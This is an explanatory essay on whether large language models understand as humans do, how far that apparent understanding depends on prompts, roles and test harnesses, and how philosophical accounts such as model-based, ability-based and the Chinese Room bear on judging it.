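# Whether language models understand as humans do, and how far their apparent understanding depends on the frame a person sets

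## What the question is, and what is meant by a frame

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to write computer code, summarise contracts, tutor children and talk through medical symptoms. The answers often read as if written by someone who understood the subject. Computer scientists, linguists, psychologists and philosophers still disagree about whether anything in the machine does understand, and in what sense.

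The same model can give a thoughtful answer or a useless one to essentially the same question, depending on its instructions, the role someone has assigned to it and the wording of the question. So a person who is impressed or unimpressed by a model should ask how much of that impression came from the model and how much from whoever set up the conversation.

### How a language model produces text

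Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are strings of characters that may be whole words, punctuation marks or meaningless fragments. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and represents as the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The cut after "h" does not follow the word's structure. The model turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers that can encode possible meanings of the token. Layers of an operation called attention then mix information from the earlier text into each vector. The vector for "bat" might start out with traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose those of the animal if "baseball" appeared earlier in the text. The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

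The probabilities come from training. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network and at each position compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the network's billions of weights to reduce the penalty. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may well continue with more questions, as on an exam paper.

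Developers make an assistant model by training the base model further. Instruction tuning uses pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Developers also train newer "reasoning" models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that instruction tuning and human feedback change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. A person therefore cannot strip a polite filter off an assistant to interview a neutral "model itself" underneath.

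When a user sends a question, the model computes probabilities for the first token of the answer, the software picks one, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. Write $q$ for the question, $F$ for all the other text in front of the model, and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for the tokens of the answer. Then the probability of the whole answer is

$$p(a \mid F, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(a_t \mid F, q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

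$F$ appears in every factor. The question enters the formula in the same way as instructions, examples and earlier remarks, and a change to any of them can shift every probability that follows.

The way a token is picked matters too. Developers usually expose a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, halving the temperature changes them to about 94 and 6 percent, while doubling it changes them to about 67 and 33 percent. Lin therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the answers people see, each of which is a single sample.

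### The layers of the frame

The frame is everything around a question that indicates to the model what kind of speaker it is and what kind of exchange it is in: instructions, role, examples, wording and tools. Whoever sets the frame is the supervisor, a job that several people usually share without consulting one another.

| Layer | Who usually sets it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Training into an assistant | Developer | The default persona, that is, the character the model speaks as |
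| System prompt | Developer, or the operator of a product built on the model | Standing instructions that come before anything the user writes |
| Harness | Tester | The software around the model: memory, tools, number of attempts |
| Question format | Tester | Multiple choice, a single word or free text; whether worked examples come first |
| Role | User | Whom the model should speak as in this conversation |
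| Wording | User | What the question mentions, assumes or gives away |

The middle column is only a rule of thumb. In a finished product the developer builds the harness, but a tester who reaches the model through a programming interface often writes the system prompt and acts as the user too. Training differs from the other items on the list because it works through the weights and adds no text to $F$. It is included because it determines what sort of speaker the model produces when nobody has specified one.

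Suppose a fly is sitting in a sealed jar on a scale, and a pupil asks a homework assistant whether the reading changes when the fly takes off and hovers. On average it does not, because the wings hold the fly up by pushing air down, and that push reaches the bottom of the jar. The company behind the assistant has asked for step-by-step explanations in the system prompt. The pupil tells the model that it is her physics teacher and that she keeps wondering where the air under the wings goes. The model replies that the air presses on the bottom of the jar with a force equal to the fly's weight, so the reading stays the same. A tester gives the same model the puzzle through a script that allows one attempt and one word, and it wrongly answers "lighter".

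Neither the pupil's conversation nor the tester's log is enough on its own to judge whether the model understands the physics. The model appears to understand it in the conversation but not in the log. However, the tester's format left the model no room to work anything out, and the pupil gave away most of the puzzle, since the hard part is noticing that the air matters at all.

The journalist Béchard asked Anthropic's Claude 4 whether it was conscious. In Scientific American's *Claude 4 Chatbot Raises Questions about AI Consciousness*, Béchard explained that the model's system prompt included an instruction to stay open to the possibility and to give neither a flat yes nor a flat no. This was a spoken paraphrase, so the prompt's wording may differ. A user might have taken a searching, undecided reply for introspection, but the reply would have come at least partly from the developer's instruction.

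Lin cites figures on the effect of the harness, though they come from older models. GeneGPT, a system that connected OpenAI's Codex model to public genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a benchmark of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. This large gap is weak evidence about understanding, since the databases supplied facts that the other models lacked.

The medical trials that Lin describes provide stronger evidence. In a 2024 randomised trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. A follow-up trial used the same cases and scoring but changed the procedure so that the clinician and the model each made an independent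 assessment, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two. Clinicians using this procedure scored 82 to 85 percent, compared with 75 percent for those with conventional resources. Lin concludes that the workflow had changed but the model had not, so evaluators should judge the deployed configuration and record its prompts, tools and settings. Both trials measured people together with a model, so they cannot show what GPT-4 understood about medicine. They do show how much a judgment of GPT-4 in diagnosis could depend on people's choices about how to use it.

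### Three questions that people run together

"Does it understand?" can mean at least three things:

1. Does the model understand anything at all?
2. Does it understand as humans do?
3. How much of an apparent understanding did the supervisor supply?

A yes to understanding of some kind is compatible with a no to understanding of the human kind. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has written for years on the limits of AI, warns in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that models which appear to understand language need not understand it as humans do. Taken strictly, that leaves open whether they understand it in some other way. Lin does take a position on both: current models show substantial "functional understanding" in bounded domains, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and they lack the embodied, experiential understanding that people have.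 One can reject either half and still find the separation useful. A good deal of the public quarrel seems to be between people who deny the human kind and people who affirm the functional kind, and those two camps may not disagree about anything. (Which sense of "understanding" a claim needs is something the person making the claim has to fix.)

How much the user contributes is a separate question. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. He thought most people would deny that the ant had drawn Churchill, since it knows nothing of Churchill or of drawing. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* applies the story to today's systems. The likeness in the sand depends on the person who sees it. A language model's user plays a larger part, because they help to steer the output as well as interpret it.

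An early case was LaMDA, a Google chatbot that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the company, declared sentient in 2022. Noema's *The Model Is The Message* traced LaMDA's "personality" largely to the prompt and the dialogue itself, so much of what Lemoine heard was what he had asked for. The essay also draws a distinction that sceptics tend to overlook between ELIZA, the 1966 chatbot, which replied from a script, and LaMDA, which composed new sentences in response to the conversation. Even if a user projects a person onto the machine, it may still have some ability worth explaining. Similarly, a large contribution from the supervisor does not prove that the model understands nothing, since a student who needs a hint may understand quite a lot once she has it. Nor does a small contribution prove that the model's understanding is human.

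Consciousness, meaning whether there is any inner experience, is a separate question. Edward Wasserman, who has studied learning in pigeons for more than forty years, says in *The Evolutionary Arc From Pigeon Brains to Machine Consciousness* (Nautilus) that he is highly sceptical of equating intelligent behaviour with subjective experience. His pigeons learn tasks that he thinks would defeat most people. A model might use a concept correctly without experiencing anything, so we should not treat evidence for or against understanding as evidence for or against consciousness.

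### Why the answer matters to someone who must rely on a system

Anyone who relies on a model will eventually use it on a case that nobody tested. There is some reason to expect the model to keep answering correctly if it understands the subject, and much less if it has only learned patterns that happened to cover the test.

The Harvard Gazette describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, and his colleagues trained a model on street directions around Manhattan. Of the routes it then gave, 99 percent were accurate. But when the researchers tried to piece together the map that the routes implied, they got invented roads, leaps across Central Park and diagonals through the city's grid. The model was built for one experiment, so the result does not carry over directly to a commercial assistant, but it shows that a model can score almost perfectly without a sound picture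 of its subject. The faulty map matters little to a driver who wants the usual routes, but it might matter a lot to a dispatcher who has to send ambulances round a closed bridge.

In the CITP Blog's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Mitchell connects finding out the nature of these systems' intelligence with finding out how far to trust them. Narayanan wants evaluators to go beyond accuracy. Stratos Idreos, a computer scientist at Harvard, however, expects custom-built models to help find cures for rare diseases even if they do not know what a disease is, and would call that useful whether or not it counts as understanding. He has a point when somebody can check each output before acting on it, but otherwise it still matters whether the model understands.

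The supervisor's contribution matters here too, and buyers tend to overlook it. A hospital that watches a vendor's demonstration sees how the model responds to the vendor's prompts, but in daily use the prompts will come from the hospital's own tired staff.

### A live dispute

In September 2026 the magazine *Undark* published interviews by Sara Talpos with five experts on whether AI can ever match human intelligence. In a commentary on the interviews, *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?*, Downes (2026) reports that the five mostly hold machine and human intelligence to be fundamentally different. The linguist Emily Bender, for example, says the difference lies in how humans attach meaning to words. Downes complains that the interviews do not explain what makes the difference, and suspects that the experts do not know, because nobody can say how humans attach meaning to words. He thinks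 the two kinds of intelligence are fundamentally the same, with limited differences that come from what each is physically made of.

Outside that group the spread is wider:

- Cheryl Chen, a philosopher at Harvard, holds that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not.
- Vafa looks for a world model, an internal picture of the subject that stays stable in unfamiliar conditions, and finds those of current language models lacking. On what understanding would even be, he sees "definitely no consensus".
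- Keller and Eisenmann think that critics who point to the simplicity of next-token training misunderstand what optimisation can produce. They want to keep the possibility of machine cognition open without denying the differences from humans.
- Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, go furthest. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* excerpts, they argue that by reasonable standards generally intelligent artificial systems already exist.

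The *Undark* interviews and the *Nature* comment are about intelligence, a related term that is no clearer than understanding. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on “Intelligence” and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers in fields from machine learning to neuroscience because it was not clear what researchers meant by intelligence. Some of the disagreement is surely about words, but not all of it. A language model could meet or fail Vafa's requirement of a stable world model, and Cheryl Chen's requirement would exclude a system that handles only text, however well it answered.

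### The order of the work

Someone who has to judge a particular system need not wait for the philosophers to agree. The work goes in this order, with the fly in the jar as the example:

1. State the claim. "This assistant, as the homework company has set it up, understands why the scale does not move" is something one can test. "AI understands physics" is not.
2. Decide what counts as evidence, and in particular whether a correct answer can count at all.
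3. Control the frame. Take out the pupil's remark about the air, give the model room to reason, and try it with and without the role of teacher.
4. Vary the problem. Replace the jar with a wire cage hung from a spring balance, so that the air escapes and the reading should drop. A model that has only learned "the reading stays the same" will now get it wrong.
5. Look inside the model, where the developer allows it, for what the answer rests on.
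6. Judge what the system is able to do, and under which frames.

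## Stating the claim: which system, which subject, which sense of understanding

Claims about machine understanding have the form "S understands T", where S is a system and T is whatever it supposedly understands. Huili Chen, Stephen Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, a review that draws on philosophy, psychology and computer science, want people to be precise about S, about T and about the verb between them. They propose five steps for anyone who makes such a claim or checks one:

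1. Specify the system S.
2. Specify the subject T.
3. Choose the notion of understanding, with any further requirements.
4. Check that the evidence fits that notion and covers the whole claim. If it does not, narrow S or T.
5. Answer: S does, or does not, understand T.

Only the last two steps need test results. At the fourth step, the judge often finds that the evidence covers a smaller system or a narrower subject than the claim, and has to return to the first step.

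### Which system

Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which one can specify S. "The model understands logic problems" makes a different claim at each.

| Level | What counts as S | The claim about logic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Base | A kind of architecture or technique, before anyone trains an instance of it | Language models of this kind understand them |
| Trained | One finished model with frozen weights | GPT-4 understands them |
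| Embedded | That model with resources it draws on while running, such as a search tool or a person's instructions | GPT-4 understands them when a person prompts it step by step |
| Distributed | The model and the resource as a single unit | GPT-4 and the person, together, understand them |

(The "base system" here is not a base model, which already counts as a trained system in this scheme.)

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo own a cat, a dog and a fish, one each. Ana cannot live with fur, and Ben's pet does not bark. Asked with no help who owns the dog, a model answers "Ben". A person then asks it which pet Ana could live with, and after that which of the other two Ben could own. The model answers fish, then cat, and concludes that Cleo owns the dog.

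The claim "it understands the puzzle" looks false of the trained system, since the model got the answer wrong without help. It might be true of the embedded system, because the model made each deduction correctly with step-by-step help. It is true of the pair, but not very interesting, because whoever asked those two questions in that order had probably already solved the puzzle.

The embedded and distributed claims describe the same conversation but lead to different expectations about the next one. An embedded claim treats the help as a condition, as when we say that a student understands first-order logic if she has pencil and paper. It should still hold with a different helper who gives the same help. A distributed claim is only about this pair, which may understand something that neither member understands alone. The kind of help also matters. "Work through this step by step" fits any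 puzzle, so it is close to pencil and paper, whereas "Which pet could Ana live with?" does part of the deduction.

Commercial products make these levels hard to tell apart. A product that looks like one model may send each query to one of several models, or switch between modes of reasoning. Chen and colleagues suggest that if the developer does not disclose this, researchers may have to make their claim at whatever level they can access.

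Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, adds that a claim about a capacity should specify the time, range of tasks, inputs and resources, so that none of them changes unnoticed during an argument. A model's weights can change after a mistake during training, but not once they are frozen. If two chatbots run on identical weights but only one keeps notes between sessions, "It can learn a user's preferences" might be true only of the one that keeps notes.

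### Which subject

T should be specified just as carefully. "Understands language" could refer to word meanings, to English syntax, or to what speakers imply without saying it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone who praises a colleague only for always being on time. Language models can infer that the speaker may not think much of the colleague. The textbook describes the field as "deeply divided" on whether a system that draws this inference understands what it reads. A judge who writes "understands conversational implication" for T limits the claim to one part of language, but still has to decide whether drawing such inferences counts as understanding.

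A claim that a model understood a sentence may be about the words or about the situation they describe. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) argues that the brain's language system builds only a shallow representation of meaning, and that deeper understanding needs knowledge and mental processes outside that system. The clearest artificial examples of the shallow kind are early language models such as GPT-2, from 2019. Someone who says that GPT-2 understood a sentence about a kettle boiling over may mean that it processed the words properly, or that it had some idea of what happens to the stove. The first claim could be true without the second.

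Wu distinguishes using a body of knowledge from being able to acquire it. Two systems could have the same accurate map of six places and the same program for searching it. Both could then find the shortest route between any two places, even routes nobody has asked about before. Suppose both then receive reports on a new area, covering all fifteen possible connections between six places. One records a new map, while the other keeps reasoning correctly with its old one. No test on the old map could have revealed this difference, so "it understands this network" and "it can come to understand a network" need different tests. Wu therefore wants anyone who reports that a model "learned the concept" to say whether somebody gave it the rule, whether it inferred the rule from examples, and whether it kept the rule afterwards.

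### Which sense: two programs that predict a fall

To show what hangs on the verb, Chen and colleagues describe two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of observed distances and returns the entry for the time it receives. EQUATION computes

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For a fall of 2 seconds that gives ½ × 9.8 × 4 = 19.6 metres. On a particular test LOOK-UP is right on 83 percent of the inputs and EQUATION on 76 percent. The imaginary Dr Benchmark, for whom a test score is at least part of what understanding is, concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Decode, for whom a score is only indirect evidence of something inside, prefers EQUATION. They agree about both scores.

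EQUATION loses marks because it leaves out air resistance. Chen and colleagues do not give the individual answers, but some are easy to fill in by assuming that the ball has a terminal speed of 43 metres per second, which is roughly right for a baseball, that drag grows with the square of the speed, and that an answer within 10 percent counts as correct.

| Time of fall | Actual distance | LOOK-UP | EQUATION |
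|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4.9 m | 4.9 m, correct | 4.9 m, correct |
| 2 s | 19.0 m | 19.0 m, correct | 19.6 m, correct |
| 2.5 s | 29.1 m | no entry | 30.6 m, correct |
| 5 s | 102.6 m | 102.6 m, correct | 122.5 m, wrong |

With this ball, EQUATION goes wrong on falls longer than about three and a half seconds, and LOOK-UP fails on any time missing from its table. On a test of 100 inputs, LOOK-UP gets its 83 if 17 of the times are missing from the table, and EQUATION gets its 76 if 24 of the falls are too long for it. If the tester had included 34 missing times and the same 24 long falls, LOOK-UP would have scored 66 and EQUATION still 76, reversing Dr Benchmark's verdict without any change to either program.

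**Model-based accounts** hold that understanding consists in having the right internal representations or processes. They imply that EQUATION understands more than LOOK-UP, whatever their scores, because only EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time. A model-based account can thus distinguish between two systems that have given identical answers in every case so far, and it offers a reason to expect success on cases that nobody has tried.

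It is hard to say which internal properties count and to find them. Chen and colleagues warn that the available methods work under limited conditions and can be unreliable. A representation might also go unused. If scans showed that a person's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but she constantly misapplied it, most of us would hesitate to say that she understood it. Definitions of a world model usually rule this out by requiring the representation to affect behaviour. Chen and colleagues wonder whether that requirement implicitly introduces an ability-based account, and it seems to.

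*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) rejects the whole approach. It follows the philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains representation in terms of the social practice of giving and assessing reasons, not the other way round. On this view, making a world model richer brings it no closer to meaning without such a practice, because every model leaves things out and only people can determine which omissions are correct. If this is right, examining a system's internals could never show that it understands. But the argument depends on Brandom's order of explanation, which defenders of model-based accounts need not accept. It also doesn't remove the practical reason for wanting to know whether a program contains a table or a formula.

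**Ability-based accounts** hold that understanding consists in what a system can do, and that its internal workings matter only as a cause of that ability. A precursor is Wittgenstein's view that to understand the word "bottle" is to be able to use it appropriately in different situations. Such accounts suit the way researchers already work, since researchers can measure performance. They need not favour LOOK-UP. If the ability in question is predicting falls in general, a single time missing from the table is enough to show that LOOK-UP lacks it.

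But one missing time is a weak test. A slightly better table program could draw a straight line between its entries for 2 and 3 seconds (19.0 and 41.0 metres) and return 30.0 metres for 2.5 seconds, which is closer to the true value than EQUATION's answer. This is a small instance of the main problem for ability-based accounts, which is how to infer an ability from observed performance. After a run of good predictions, should one credit EQUATION with understanding falling objects, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum?

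Performance can also be misleading. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes how BERT, a 2018 language model, came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments. Other researchers found that words such as "not" in the answer options helped predict the correct choice. When they changed the data so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to the level of guessing.

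A **hybrid** account can combine the two. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) sets three conditions for understanding a property of something. The system must contain an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, stable principles must link that model to the thing itself, and the model must support reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks that deep learning systems often meet all three conditions but fall short of the scientific ideal, partly because their understanding unifies different phenomena only weakly. A hybrid account addresses both representations that a system doesn't use and scores that it gets by luck, but it requires a judge to collect evidence about both the system's internals and its performance.

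### Causal history and experience

Chen and colleagues add two requirements that either core account could include. The first is the right causal history. For example, an image classifier trained on a well-known set of photographs labels a picture "class 949". That label is about strawberries only because the training pictures in the class showed strawberries and the people who sorted them had strawberries in mind.

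An AI therapist illustrates the appeal of the requirement. Suppose the therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. Another Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that sessions with her would have left the system in exactly the same internal state. Many people would say that the therapist understands the first Alex but not the second, and only the history separates the two cases. The requirement is also awkward, because no test of the current system could reveal that difference, so a judge who adopts it needs records of training and use.

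Philosophers also disagree about whether a person's understanding depends on how it was acquired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) recounts Jonathan Kvanvig's example of someone who reads an error-filled history of the Comanche, and whose dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. Kvanvig thinks this reader could come to understand the subject. Duncan Pritchard and others reply that a person understands something only if they came to grasp it in the right way, not by sheer luck of this kind.

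The requirement gives mixed results for the two programs. If somebody measured real falls to fill LOOK-UP's table, the program has a direct link to real objects falling through air, but what it understands on that basis is too narrow to call "gravity". The example does not specify where EQUATION came from. Chen and colleagues think its formula suggests that real measurements shaped it too, and that it might be credited with understanding the broader subject. With language models, the dispute is over whether it is enough to be linked to the world through the people who wrote the training text, which the next section discusses.

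The second added requirement is subjective experience. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, a mother says that her thirteen-year-old daughter does not know what love is. She means that the girl has not experienced love, even if she knows the word. Similarly, understanding someone's grief may require some idea of what grief feels like. The requirement is plausible for subjects like these, but it adds nothing for falling objects, and it does not distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION.

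Requiring experience has two further problems. Researchers have no widely accepted way to measure experience in a machine, so a judge who requires it will usually be unable to decide whether the machine understands. Experience may also be only a route to understanding. Perhaps nobody can build an adequate internal model of love without having loved, but in that case the understanding consists of the internal model rather than the experience used to build it.

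This requirement is different from the *feeling* of understanding, though the two are easy to confuse. The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly mistaken.

### What philosophers ask of people

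These accounts all draw on older work on human understanding, most of which starts from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts connect. A person can know an isolated fact, such as that it is raining, while knowing little else about the weather. But a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen before and predict how changing one part will affect the rest.

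James Woodward turned this into a test of whether someone can answer the question "What if things had been different?" Suppose the question is how far the ball would fall in 2 seconds on the Moon, where $g$ is about 1.6. Anyone who can change that one number in EQUATION gets ½ × 1.6 × 4 = 3.2 metres, which is right because the Moon has no air to slow the ball. LOOK-UP has no such number to change, and drawing lines between its entries does not help. What-if questions therefore suit both kinds of judge, because Dr Benchmark can score the answers and Dr Decode can treat them as signs of internal structure.

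Alison Hills requires something similar for understanding, which she calls cognitive control. Someone may accept on another's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, and still have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the claim. To understand why giving is right, she must be able to draw a variety of inferences from that connection. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa argue that abilities of this sort are already part of ordinary knowledge, and so are not special to understanding.

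Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, puts the gap between knowing why and understanding why into logical notation. Let $t:\varphi$ mean that $t$ explains the fact $\varphi$, and let $K_i$ mean that person $i$ knows what follows. Then

$$\text{knowing why: } \exists t\, K_i(t:\varphi) \qquad \text{understanding why: } \exists t_1 \exists t_2\, K_i(t_2:(t_1:\varphi)).$$

The second formula also requires an explanation, $t_2$, of why the first explanation, $t_1$, explains anything. A child whose parents tell her that faulty wiring burned the house down knows why it burned, but she doesn't yet understand why if she has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Similarly, an assistant that says the scale under the fly's jar stays steady because air presses on the bottom of the jar has supplied $t_1$, but it still has to explain how the hovering fly produces that pressure.

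Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding in general, and Keller and Eisenmann later adopt this description as their starting point. On this account, understanding rests on concepts, which are mental models of things, situations and events in the world and of one's own self and inner states. Understanding comes from coherent, hierarchical relations among these concepts, including knowledge of what causes what. It lets people predict, generalise, draw analogies, reason about what did not happen, intervene to test a hypothesis, and explain themselves to others, all from fairly little data. Astronomy moved toward this kind of causal understanding. Ptolemy tracked the planets with circles upon circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton then gave the cause in a short law of gravity.

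In Chen and colleagues' terms, this is mainly a model-based account, with the abilities as the benefit. Mitchell and Krakauer acknowledge that "humanlike understanding" has no rigorous definition. In 2023 they thought that language models lacked these abilities, apart from limited signs of them. As a description of performance, that no longer holds up well, since Keller and Eisenmann point to models that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Such results do not show whether the models rely on anything like human concepts. Mitchell and Krakauer allowed that statistical correlations on a vast scale might amount to a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

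Understanding also comes in degrees, and each account measures depth differently:

- On a model-based account, one model is deeper than another if it contains more basic principles. Newton's laws beat Kepler's, because one can derive Kepler's from them.
- On an ability-based account, depth is success across a wider range of cases.
- If causal history matters, a system that has had pictures as well as words probably understands strawberries better than one that has had words alone.
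- If experience matters, it helps to have eaten one.

A judge also has to decide how much understanding is enough. By primary school standards, a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round understands why the Earth orbits the Sun. People in an astrophysics seminar might disagree, and an undergraduate who meets their standard might still fail before a panel of experts. Wei argues that nobody loses any understanding between these settings and that only the standard rises. Wei's logic therefore replaces the single verb "understand" with a series of levels, from minimal through everyday and scientific to ideal understanding. Anyone who meets a higher standard also meets the lower ones for the same fact.

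*Explicating objectual understanding* breaks degrees of understanding down further. How well someone understands a subject by means of a theory depends on how well she can use the theory, how well it fits the facts, and how well justified she is in relying on it. To understand the subject at all, she must also be sufficiently committed to the theory. That condition is easy to overlook with people, but it is an open question whether language models meet it, since it is controversial whether they believe anything.

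### Fitting the claim to the evidence

Step 4 mostly involves narrowing the claim. Suppose the homework company from the previous section tests its assistant, with the company's system prompt in place, on fifty new puzzles about objects in sealed containers, and the assistant solves nearly all of them. On an ability-based account, this is good evidence that the assistant, with that prompt, understands forces in closed containers at school level. It is poor evidence that "the model understands mechanics", a claim that drops the system prompt from S and makes T much broader. On a model-based account, even the narrow claim needs further support, because a test score is only indirect evidence of understanding.

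A score can also mean less for a machine than for a person. When law students pass the bar exam, examiners infer knowledge, experience and abilities that the exam did not directly test. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored in the top tenth. But it had no experience of legal practice, and it may have lacked the ability to generalise that the exam is supposed to indicate in humans. Making the same inference about a machine therefore requires a separate justification.

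The choice of account in step 3 should depend on why the judge wants the answer. If the system is a tool, performance matters most, so an ability-based account is the natural choice. A model-based account is more useful to researchers who study a chess program to learn how it wins. For a companion or a therapist, causal history and perhaps experience matter more. These are sensible defaults, but someone who must rely on a tool in untested cases also has reason to care about how it works internally.

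### When two judges mean different things

Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has found internal layers that correspond to key features of anxiety. Another has excellent benchmark results, a third has the system's training history, and the fourth has an argument about whether it can feel anxious. They could collect evidence for years without coming closer to agreement, because each would consider the others' findings irrelevant. Meanwhile, a regulator may be waiting to hear whether the system can treat patients.

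Real cases are less tidy, but the Manhattan experiment from the previous section, where the model gave accurate routes but had an impossible map, comes close. One judge says the model understands how to get around Manhattan, and another says it does not understand Manhattan at all. They may agree about every route and street, but they have different subjects in mind and probably different accounts of understanding.

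In March 2025 the Computer History Museum held a debate between the linguist Emily Bender and the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck on whether language models really understand. According to the museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender argued that human understanding draws on context and on signals from the speaker, whereas the models train only on the form of words. In her view, a chatbot makes sense because the people talking to it make sense of it. Bubeck held that whether a system understands depends on who is judging. He thought that benchmarks do not show understanding, and that people can judge it only by interacting with a system and probing how deep it can go.

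Bender seems to argue that understanding requires a certain causal history, and that the human half of a distributed system does the sense-making. Bubeck judges understanding by ability and sets a demanding test. If a model proved a hard new theorem, he would treat that as considerable evidence of understanding, but it would not affect her argument. So before two people argue about results, each should say what result would change their verdict. If they name different kinds of thing, more testing will not settle their disagreement. If they name the same experiment but expect different outcomes, their disagreement is factual and they can run the experiment.

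In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, reported by Mitchell and Krakauer, 51 percent agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand natural language "in some nontrivial sense", and 49 percent disagreed. Each researcher had to decide what counted as a nontrivial sense, so two researchers could have given opposite answers while expecting the same things of every future model.

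## Whether good answers can count as evidence at all

Some philosophers and linguists hold that no answer from a computer, however good, can show that it understands. The best-known arguments for this view are older than today's chatbots and differ in their assumptions. Some apply to any program, while others apply only to systems trained solely on text.

For each argument that language models don't understand, it is useful to check whether it still works against a model that takes in images and can act. It is also useful to check whether the argument would show that other people understand nothing, because if it would, something is wrong with it.

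### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle criticized claims about a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A reader can tell that he did not eat it, although the story never says so. Schank's program could also give that kind of answer, because it held general information about restaurants. Some people in AI concluded that the program literally understood the story.

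Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, going only by their shapes. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands out answers, but he knows none of this. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The argument then goes:

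1. A person can run any program by following its rules.
2. A person who ran a program for Chinese in this way would not understand Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
4. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant that the person lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either.

Searle accepts that machines can think. He says that brains are machines and that an artificial one could think if it had the same causal powers, meaning whatever it is about brain tissue that produces understanding. He also accepts that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands French better than German, but he says the computer has no understanding at all.

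Most of the dispute is about step 2. Searle tests theories of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory says. In the room, it would be like shuffling symbols he doesn't understand. But it's easy to miss the scale when picturing a man with a rulebook. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications per token. At one per second without stopping, the man would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. This makes one wonder how far to trust an intuition about step 2, though it doesn't refute the step.

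The man's experience may also be the wrong place to look for understanding. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, the blogger Andy Masley (2026) argues that human thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness. If so, the man's report that he feels no understanding is weaker evidence than Searle needs. Masley compares "understand" with "lift". Only people and animals used to lift things, but nobody objects to saying that a forklift does. Searle would put the forklift with the automatic door that "knows" when to open, where the word is a metaphor. Which of them is right about "understand" depends on the sense of the word, and the story of the room cannot settle which sense to use.

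The **systems reply** holds that the whole system understands Chinese, and that the man is only one part of it, along with the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese, so nothing in him would. Some defenders say that he now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that one can also describe a stomach as processing information, but nobody thinks stomachs understand.

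Memorising the rules proves less than Searle thinks. Suppose the rulebook held a chess program instead, with every position written as a string of digits. The man memorises it and beats a grandmaster by post without ever learning that chess is involved. He would sincerely deny that he can play, yet something there plays excellent chess. So it would be a mistake to infer that the system cannot play chess because the man cannot and the system is part of him. Searle's argument needs understanding to differ from chess in this respect. It might differ if understanding requires experience, because nothing suggests a second stream of experience in the man's head, but if understanding is an ability, it is hard to see why it would. Still, this reply only blocks Searle's inference. It gives no reason to believe that the system does understand, and Searle is right to complain about that.

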